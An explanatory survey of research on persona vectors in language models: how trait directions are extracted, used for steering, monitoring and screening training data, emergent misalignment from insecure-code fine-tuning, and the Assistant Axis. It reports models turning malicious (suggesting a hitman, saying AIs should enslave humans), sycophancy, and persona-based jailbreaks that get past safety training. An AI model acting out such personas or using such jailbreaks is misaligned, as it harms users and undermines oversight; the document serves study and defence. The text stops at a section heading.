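# Persona and misaligned-persona directions in language models of different sizes

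## Characters, activations and model size: the background

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The same model can write as different characters, such as a patient tutor or the villain of a thriller. Researchers call such a character a persona, and they also use the word for a single disposition such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). Many personas correspond to directions in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. Researchers can measure how far the activations extend along one of these directions, or push them along it to change the model's behaviour. Training on a small amount of harmful data can shift a model along a "misaligned persona" direction, after which it behaves badly on subjects that the data didn't cover. Researchers know much less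 about how all this depends on the model's size.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The resulting base model has no fixed speaker and continues whatever text it is given, such as a political speech or a forum quarrel.

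Doing this well requires some representation of who is talking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story written partly by the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To produce such a passage, a network has to keep track of what each character wants and knows.

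A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", puts the request in the user's turn, and lets the model write the Assistant's turn. In 2021, researchers put fourteen sample conversations before the request so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation.

Post-training makes that character permanent, or nearly permanent. Developers fine-tune the base model (train it further) on curated conversations, then usually apply reinforcement learning or a related method that favours the replies people prefer. This produces an instruct model, whose default character is the Assistant persona. The other characters remain, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that post-training steers a model towards one region of the space of personas but "only loosely tethers" it there.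 Researchers disagree about how far the description of a model as playing characters holds for larger models.

### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in the terms that most later work on directions uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Within each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network works on each token separately. The residual stream is the running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

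No single entry in this list needs to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we rotated the whole space, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it in the same way, the model would behave exactly as before. This is one reason to look for meaning in directions, which may run across many entries.

As a toy example, suppose a model's residual stream had only two numbers per token. Its activations average (1, 2) when it answers kindly and (4, 6) when it answers maliciously. Subtracting the kind average from the malicious one gives (3, 4), the persona vector for malice. Its length is 5, the square root of 9 + 16. Dividing the vector by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but a length of 1.

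Suppose the model answers a new question and the activation is (2, 1). The activation's projection is the distance it extends along the malice direction. To calculate it, we take the dot product of the activation and the direction, multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. This is closer to the kind average's projection of 2.2 than to the malicious average's 7.2, so the new answer looks kind.

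Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text. For example, adding five times the unit vector, or (3, 4), changes the activation (2, 1) to (5, 5) and raises its projection from 2 to 7. If the direction controls malice, this should make the answer malicious, and subtracting the same vector from a malicious activation should make the answer less malicious.

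Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, ignoring their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If another researcher used different questions and obtained (4, 3) as the vector for malice, its cosine similarity with (3, 4) would be 24/25, or 0.96, and the two researchers would have found nearly the same direction. The vector (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 with (3, 4), so steering along it would not change the malice projection.

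Real residual streams have thousands of entries, but the calculations are the same. What the example takes for granted is that malice lies along a straight line at all. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims within it:

- a simple classifier can read a concept off the activations;
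- moving the activations along certain directions changes the output accordingly;
- an activation is a sum of such directions.

Under the hypothesis, a larger projection also means that the concept is more strongly present (*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, 2026).

There is strong evidence that models represent concepts approximately linearly, but the direction a researcher finds for a concept may still be the wrong one. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples may therefore include other features that happened to vary with the target. For example, if the malicious answers in the sample were also shorter, the "malice" vector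 will partly represent brevity.

Steering is also less reliable than the toy arithmetic suggests. Its effects are roughly linear for small pushes and taper off for larger ones, according to *Belief Dynamics*. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews earlier findings that a vector that works on average can have no effect or the opposite effect on some prompts, and that strong steering degrades the text. Braun tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistant behaviour and personality. It worked more reliably when the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the resulting vector. Braun thinks the most likely explanation is that some behaviours are not close enough to linear for one vector to capture them.

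### What changes with size

Model size means the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. A larger model normally has more layers and a wider residual stream, as in the open model families Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The figures for Llama 3 come from Meta's report, and those for Gemma 2 come from *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024).

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width of the residual stream |
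|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 26 | 2,304 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 42 | 3,584 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 46 | 4,608 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 |

Depth and width do not grow at the same rate as models get larger. Gemma 2 27B has only four more layers than Gemma 2 9B (B stands for billion parameters), and most of its additional parameters are in larger feed-forward networks. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the 0.6B and 1.7B models both have 28 layers, and the 4B and 8B models both have 36 (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*).

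Differences in depth and width make directions hard to compare across models. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way up the smallest Gemma 2 model but only a quarter of the way up Llama 3 70B. A direction has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B and 8,192 in the 70B model, so the cosine similarity between them is undefined. Even if the widths matched, cosine similarity would be of little use, because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates. Researchers have to compare something else, such as relative depth, the effect of steering, or how each model arranges the same characters.

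The training recipe often changes with model size. Google trained the 27B Gemma 2 model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, but trained the 9B and 2B models by distillation, on 8 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. In distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each next token. The Qwen Team also used distillation from larger models in post-training its smaller ones, and Meta used its 405B model to improve the 8B and 70B models at the same stage. A difference between a small and a large model in one family may therefore reflect the use of a larger model in training the small one, or the amount of training text, rather than the number of parameters.

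Even that number needs care. In a dense model, such as Llama 3 or Gemma 2, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with a pool of smaller ones, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give a simplified way to count. With N experts, of which each token uses K:

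total parameters = always-used parameters + N × parameters per expert

active parameters = always-used parameters + K × parameters per expert

The parameters that every token uses include attention, the router and the token vectors. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active for each token, and uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer per token. These figures imply that every token uses the same roughly 8 billion parameters outside the experts, which is why a token activates about 9% of the model but only 6% of the experts.

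Ranking models by total parameters can give a different order from ranking them by active parameters. Llama 4 Maverick has 402 billion total parameters, far more than the Qwen model, but its 17 billion active parameters are fewer than the Qwen model's. Anyone claiming that some property of personas "grows with size" therefore has to specify whether size means total or active parameters. Mixture-of-experts models still have an ordinary residual stream, so researchers can look for persona directions in them just as they do in dense models.

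### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the interest in misaligned personas goes back to an experiment that became public in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it more fully in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the reply contained only code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out requests.

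The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user go through the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy, and it proposed a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. Across eight open-ended questions like these, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment and found it more pronounced in more capable models.

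In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not develop similar behaviour. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, which suggests that the effect is something other than a loss of safety training. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent that the training data imply the assistant has, as well as on the content of its replies.

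This fits an interpretation based on personas. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the reply in the training example. A malicious character is more likely than a competent, honest one to add security holes to a stranger's program without saying so, so training on such replies makes the assistant more likely to act maliciously across contexts. If the user asked for the holes, the reply no longer implies malice.

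Post-training was not necessary for the misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same data, and it gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than the instruct version. But the comparison is shaky. The fine-tuned base model answered every question with code, so the team had to embed the questions in a programming task, where it is hard to distinguish an insecure program from a malicious answer. Asking the instruct models to answer in the form of code also raised their rate of misalignment.

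The percentages depend on how the answers were judged. The team sampled many answers to each question and had the original GPT-4o score each one from 0 to 100 for coherence and, separately, for alignment with human values. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the team counted only answers with a coherence score of at least 50, and classified those with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned. For the base models, the team raised the coherence threshold to 95.

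The reported rate is thus the share of coherent answers that score below 30 for alignment. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are incoherent and 16 of the rest score below 30, its rate is 20%. A nasty but equivocal answer that scores 40 does not count as misaligned. The coherence filter also affects comparisons across sizes. If fine-tuning or steering makes a small model incoherent more often than a large one, the two rates describe different selections of answers.

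The GPT-4o experiment showed that the model's behaviour changed, but not what had changed inside it. Betley and colleagues suggest, as one hypothesis, that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so strengthening one of them spreads the harm. If so, there should be a direction for the misaligned persona, which developers might monitor or suppress. It would still be unclear whether larger models represent the assistant and its misaligned alternatives in places comparable to those in smaller models, and whether developers can control them equally well. Marks and colleagues list the effect of model scale as a topic that still needs study. The largest model in which Lu and colleagues mapped the assistant's place has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth of the 671 billion total parameters in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model.

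## How a persona vector is extracted and used

The toy calculation of a malice vector started from two average activations. To get such averages from a real model, a researcher has to make it behave maliciously at some times and not at others, check that it behaved as intended, and record its activations each time. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this process in 2025, and most later studies of persona vectors use or adapt their pipeline.

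### From a description to a direction

The researcher starts with the name of a trait and a short description. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model then writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), forty questions whose answers could show the trait, and a rubric for scoring the trait. Half of the questions are for extracting the vector and half for testing it.

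For the trait "evil", one prompt in each pair tells the model that it is an evil assistant and how to act like one, and the other tells it to be helpful. The model answers each extraction question under both prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

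The prompts don't always work, so a second language model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes the usual filter, which keeps a pair of answers if the one under the evil prompt scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also score answers for coherence and discard those below 50.

The researcher then records the residual stream at every layer while the model processes each remaining answer, and averages it over the answer's tokens. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) defines the persona vector at a given layer as the average difference within pairs:

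v = (1/n) × [(p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)]

Here n is the number of pairs that passed the filter, p₁ is the average activation for the first answer that shows the trait, and q₁ is the average activation for the other answer in that pair. The result equals the mean of the p's minus the mean of the q's.

Suppose again that the residual stream has only two numbers per token. The model's first evil answer has three tokens, with activations (2, 5), (4, 7) and (6, 6). Their average is (4, 6). The table lists this average and the averages for five other answers.

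| Question | Evil prompt: score | Evil prompt: average activation | Helpful prompt: score | Helpful prompt: average activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | (4, 6) | 0 | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 2 | 70 | (6, 4) | 5 | (3, −1) | (3, 5) |
| 3 | 10 | (−4, 2) | 0 | (2, 1) | (−6, 1) |

The model refused on question 3, so the filter drops that pair. The persona vector is the average of the other two differences, (3, 4). If we had kept the refusal, the average would have been (0, 3), whose cosine similarity with (3, 4) is only 0.8. The vector would then partly represent the difference between refusing and answering.

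Refusals also leave fewer examples to average. *Neural Transparency* (2025) warns that vectors for traits with high refusal rates may be less faithful for this reason.

The procedure produces one vector per layer, and researchers normally keep the vector that steers the model best. *Shifting the Gradient* uses the output of the 20th of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 28 layers.

Some researchers extract the vector without generating answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used 450 two-choice questions in which a user states an opinion. They compared the activations at the letter of the answer that agrees with the user to those at the letter of the other answer. The agreeing answer was A in half of the questions, because otherwise the vector could have represented a preference for one letter.

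### Steering strength and arithmetic

The simplest steering rule adds α × v to the activation h at the chosen layer, where α is the steering coefficient. The trouble is that the effect of a given α depends on the length of v and on how long the activations are to begin with, and both vary between layers and models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore use

h ← h + c × μ × (v / ‖v‖)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, so that v / ‖v‖ is the unit vector. The number μ is the mean length (or norm) of the activations at that layer in the model that they are steering, and c is the size of the push as a fraction of it. If μ is 10 and c is 0.5, our example adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4). In a model whose activations have a mean length of 40, the same c adds a vector of length 20.

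These pushes are large. For most traits in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the team set c at 0.5, which made the added vector half as long as a typical activation. Yang and colleagues use a third measure of strength, standard deviations of the projections. So a coefficient of 2 may be a much stronger push in one paper than in another.

If traits are directions, researchers should be able to scale, add and subtract them. Feng and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality. Scaling worked well for some traits. The carelessness score rose from 2.8 without steering to 83.8 at a coefficient of 1 and 96.2 at 2. Self-interest, which conflicts with safety training, rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at a coefficient of 2. Dependability was already at 93.5, so it had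 little room to rise.

Adding and subtracting vectors also gave roughly the expected results on an adapted personality questionnaire. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. However, the traits are not fully independent. The vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a positive cosine similarity, so pushing the model towards one also pushes it slightly towards the other.

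On PersonalityBench, an external test of Big Five traits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 9.60 with steering, 9.61 with fine-tuning, and 9.43 with the best prompting method. A good prompt therefore gave nearly as much control as steering.

Feng and colleagues also had models set their own steering coefficients before each reply in a role-played conversation. In the Qwen2.5 family, judges preferred the steered replies to unsteered ones 78.4% of the time at 3B, 83.4% at 7B and 85.4% at 14B. Larger models may set better coefficients, so this increase isn't evidence that they are easier to steer. The highest rate, 90.8%, also came from a relatively small model, the 4B model of the newer Qwen3 family.

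Developers can also steer a model during training. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) distinguishes preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait's vector while the model is fine-tuned on data that would teach the trait, from subtracting the vector while the model generates text. The rationale for adding the vector is that it already pushes the model toward the trait, so fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it, and developers can remove the vector afterwards.

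### Monitoring and screening

A researcher can monitor a model without intervening on it by projecting its activations onto the vector and watching for changes. In *Neural Transparency*, projections rose linearly as system prompts called for more of a trait. Lu and colleagues used projections to track how far models drift from their usual character during long conversations.

Researchers can use the same measurement to see how fine-tuning has changed a model. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They then asked each fine-tuned model 50 neutral questions and projected its answers onto eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased the most, and they increased more when the training answers were more wrong. Misalignment grew too. In models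 trained on incorrect mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the worst.

Screening applies the projection to training data before any training takes place. Yang and colleagues score an example x as

s(x) = (a(x) − m) · u

where a(x) is the average activation while the model reads the example, m is the average over all the training data they sampled for that model, and u is the unit vector for the trait. A score of zero therefore means an average training example.

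They used this to investigate where sycophancy comes from in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers have published their post-training data. These models were first trained on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then trained to favour the replies people prefer (preference training), which many researchers blame for sycophancy. Preference data scored higher than fine-tuning data only in OLMo 3. The scores were equal for SmolLM3, and preference data scored lower in Tülu 3. Supervised fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, and in each model the four highest-scoring datasets came from that stage.

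This evidence about exposure is only suggestive, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't show which data made the models sycophantic. Some of the score may also reflect a cheerful tone, since the highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested screening on a harder case. For each of 12 facts, they built two datasets that asserted the same falsehood. They produced the first by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the second by describing a world in which it was true. Training on the first dataset caused more misalignment than training on the second for 11 of the 12 facts.

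Both false datasets scored higher than matched true statements on the persona vectors for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, whereas a standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset. But the two false datasets had similar scores on every trait, including evil, so the scores did not show which one was more harmful. A developer could use such scores to find data to inspect more closely, but a low score on a handful of chosen traits is poor evidence that data is safe.

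### When persona vectors form

Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects the Assistant persona from characters the model learned in pretraining. If that is right, persona vectors should exist in base models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in 17 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-3-7B, taken between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion training tokens. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

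Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the team replaced the system prompt with a third-person description of a character called Alex, and the question with the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". For each trait, they combined 20 such openings with five versions of the description to generate 100 texts. They tested the vectors on 20 other openings, with ten continuations each.

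Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, because the method fails until a model can write coherent text that shows the trait. The steering effect for evil plateaued at about 12 billion tokens, but the effect for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining.

Because large pushes can disrupt a model in many ways, the team repeated the steering with two controls. One used random vectors of the same length, and the other used vectors computed from the same texts after randomly shuffling the labels "trait" and "no trait". Neither control had much effect on evil, impoliteness or humour, and both tended to reduce sycophancy. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

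The early vectors also steered the post-trained OLMo model, though later ones generally had a stronger effect. The early versions were crude, and most of pretraining went into refining them. Cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining started at about 0.3 and rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. The content of the traits changed too. The evil texts became more sadistic, and the sycophantic ones less often used indirectness to avoid a problem.

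Post-training mainly changed how strongly the model responded to the vectors. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the steering effect only for impoliteness. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell at the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that DPO causes most of the suppression.

DPO suppressed the model's response to steering. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B without steering and found that DPO slightly increased sycophancy on all three of their benchmarks, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The two results are compatible because a model can become harder to steer towards flattery while flattering users as much as before.

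The team repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different training recipe. Vectors for the traits were already present in its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. They transferred to the post-trained model, with less suppression overall than in OLMo. However, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the post-trained model. The increase in sadism recurred in Apertus, but the decline in indirectness did not.

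These results support the view that post-training acts on traits already formed in pretraining, at least in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They don't show whether larger models form persona vectors after a smaller share of their training, or whether post-training suppresses those vectors more in larger models.

### An audit of 53 traits

Four traits are too few to show which kinds of behaviour a vector can control. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two post-trained models: Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model with about 21 billion total parameters and 3.6 billion active ones. They scored each trait without steering and at coefficients up to 2.5, and sorted the results as follows:

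- natural: the trait scores at least 70 without steering, and steering adds at most 10 points;
- steerable: the trait scores below 70 without steering, and steering adds at least 10 points;
- intractable: the trait scores below 70 and steering adds at most 10 points, or the pipeline can't produce a usable vector.

The table gives the number of traits in each category. The row for general traits omits "evil" for gpt-oss-20b because the pipeline produced no vector for that trait in that model.

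| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable | Qwen3-8B: natural | Qwen3-8B: intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable | gpt-oss-20b: natural | gpt-oss-20b: intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| General style and character | 16 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Agentic tasks | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The natural traits were mostly those a developer would want in an assistant, such as empathy in a clinician or resourcefulness in an agent. A psychologist who had not seen the results considered 7 of the 17 clinician traits desirable, including all six natural ones. Steering most affected behaviour that training discourages or that is exaggerated. In Qwen3-8B, the most steerable traits included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination.

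A trait classed as natural may still have a direction in the model. A trait that already scores 95 cannot gain 10 points, whatever the vector does, so testing its direction requires steering away from the trait. Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. Feng and colleagues did, and a coefficient of −1 cut the score for calmness from 96.1 to 54.8. At least some default traits therefore have working directions that the audit could not have detected by steering upward.

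Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. The model showed both traits for 64 pairs, and one trait dominated for 67. For the other 40, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. All 40 of these pairs combined two steerable traits. Adding two vectors at full strength can therefore leave a model with less of both traits, which limits the vector arithmetic that worked for Feng and colleagues.

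gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil examples, so Zeng and colleagues had no activations from evil answers to average. They instead used a public fine-tuned version of the model that puts completing a task above honesty and consent. This version did write evil answers, and they extracted an "evil" vector from it in the usual way. When they added the vector to the original model at layer 14, the original model's average evil score reached 61.6.

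The standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil at all. Some failures occurred in the model's written reasoning, which identified that the output was heading towards harmful content and then changed course. Safety training had blocked the extraction of the vector and some of its effects, but the original model still responded to the vector. A model may therefore be able to express an intractable trait even when the pipeline can't extract a vector for it.

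The audit's finer distinctions are less certain because it used no random or shuffled vectors for comparison, and because gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers as well as Qwen's. The contrast between the two models could also come from their families or post-training, so it is not evidence about size.

### What a successful steer proves

Steering is a causal test. If adding a vector makes a model more malicious, and adding random vectors of the same length does not, then the vector affects something that matters for malice. This result does not establish that the vector is how the model represents malice.

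*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that this doesn't follow. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the model's output by approximately J × v, where the matrix J describes how each output changes with each entry of the activation. If J × w is zero for another vector w, then v + w has the same effect as v. For example, suppose the residual stream has three numbers and the later layers don't use the third. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 7) then steer the model identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.58, and nobody could tell from the model's output which one is the "real" malice vector.

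The argument holds for small changes to the activations, but Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support a weaker claim. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and found that the measured traits hardly changed, although the rest of the output did. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted Qwen's next-token scores by 85% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, so it clearly affected the later layers. Different vectors can therefore produce the same score for a trait while affecting the rest of the output quite differently.

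Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an evil vector from OLMo-3-7B in three ways, using descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. Each vector raised the model's evil score by about 10 to 13 points on average, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil, which a single score doesn't show. Steering with the dialogue vector led to more harm in the name of a moral cause, while the description vector led to more attacks by people who felt slighted.

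Changing the judge mattered much less. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini in the extraction from descriptions, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was at least 0.93 for all four traits. Pooling the three kinds of text did not reveal a stronger common direction. The pooled evil vector added 12.4 points on average, compared with 12.8 for the vector from descriptions alone. A persona vector is therefore one workable direction for a trait, and it depends partly on the texts used to extract it.

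## The space of characters and the assistant's place in it

A persona vector describes one trait that a researcher has chosen in advance, so it doesn't show how a model's characters are arranged relative to each other or where the default assistant sits among them. To find out, Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for hundreds of characters in the instruct models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

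### Mapping 275 roles

The team drew up 275 human and non-human roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Each role had five system prompts, and the team asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They collected another 1,200 answers for the default assistant, using either no system prompt or a bland one such as "Respond as yourself".

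GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the answers by how far the model had taken on the role. An answer counted as full role-play if the model didn't mention being an AI, and as partial role-play if it still identified as an AI but showed some attributes of the role. The team discarded the remaining answers. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial role-play, provided there were at least ten answers of that kind, and called each average a role vector. A role could have up to two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

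Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises such a collection of vectors. It subtracts their average and then finds the first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers, and that after the subtraction the role vectors are (5, 10) for consultant, (11, 2) for analyst, (−5, −10) for ghost and (−11, −2) for bard. The first component is (0.8, 0.6). The consultant and the analyst both have a projection of 10 on it, and the ghost and the bard have −10. On the second component, (−0.6, 0.8), every projection is 5 or −5. Variance here is the average squared projection, so the first component accounts for 100/(100 + 25), or 80%, of the total. PCA does not use the meanings of the roles, so researchers have to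 interpret a component by looking at the roles at its two ends.

The table gives two of the most extreme roles at each end of the first three components.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster / engineer, analyst | bohemian, wanderer / evaluator, examiner | ghost, hermit / interpreter, tutor |
| Second | chef, bartender / synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive / procrastinator, amateur | avatar, egregore / teenager, amateur |
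| Third | archaeologist, collector / teacher, tutor | caregiver, counselor / hacker, spy | idealist, survivor / robot, mathematician |

The first component runs from fantastical or unconventional characters to the sort of professional an AI assistant resembles. The three models' activations have different widths, so the team couldn't compare the components directly. Instead, they measured how similar each role vector was to the component within each model, then correlated those similarities between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models.

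Later components are less similar across models. The second has a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but Gemma's correlation with either is below 0.61. In Qwen and Llama, it seems to run from collective beings to individuals. The third has a correlation of only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's has almost nothing in common with theirs. Capturing 70% of the variation between roles takes from 4 to 19 components, depending on the model.

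These differences can't be attributed to size, because the three models come from three developers with different training data and recipes. Gemma and Qwen are also nearly the same size, and the study includes no two models from one family that differ only in size.

The default assistant lies near one end of the first component, which Lu and colleagues interpret as similarity to the assistant itself. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it is 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other nine of the top ten components. Repeating the analysis with 240 traits in place of roles gave a comparable first component, with traits such as "conscientious" and "calm" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

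How prominent this component is depends on which characters are sampled. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first component ran from private individuals to national and global institutions. This direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis in the two models, and the default assistant was far from the edge in Qwen. So similarity to the assistant is the main difference within a broad set of characters that includes ghosts and leviathans, but it need not be in every set.

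### The Assistant Axis

Because a first component can mean different things, Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis without PCA:

a = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

Here d is the average activation of the default assistant, and the r's are the role vectors from full role-play. Each layer has its own axis. At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models. (Anthropic's summary of the work uses the name for the first component itself.) The precaution mattered for Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model in the same family as Llama 3.3, because its first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, and the default assistant did not lie at one end.

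Extracting the axis doesn't require such a large set of roles. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted it again from Qwen3-32B using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published version.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues had the models play 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked them questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically took on the role but still identified as AI. Steering away from the assistant made all three more likely to stop identifying as AI. Qwen mostly invented human lives. As an economist, for example, it said it came from São Paulo. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama was evenly split between the two. Stronger steering made Gemma and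 Llama write mystical, theatrical prose.

The team also used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign a model a character who would comply with a harmful request, in order to get around its safety training. These worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without the character. Steering towards the assistant reduced the jailbreaks' success rate considerably. The steered models usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. For example, a model told to play an eco-extremist suggested boycotts instead of sabotage.

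Steering away from the assistant raised the success rate of these jailbreaks only slightly. They already worked most of the time, so there was limited room for an increase.

### The axis before post-training

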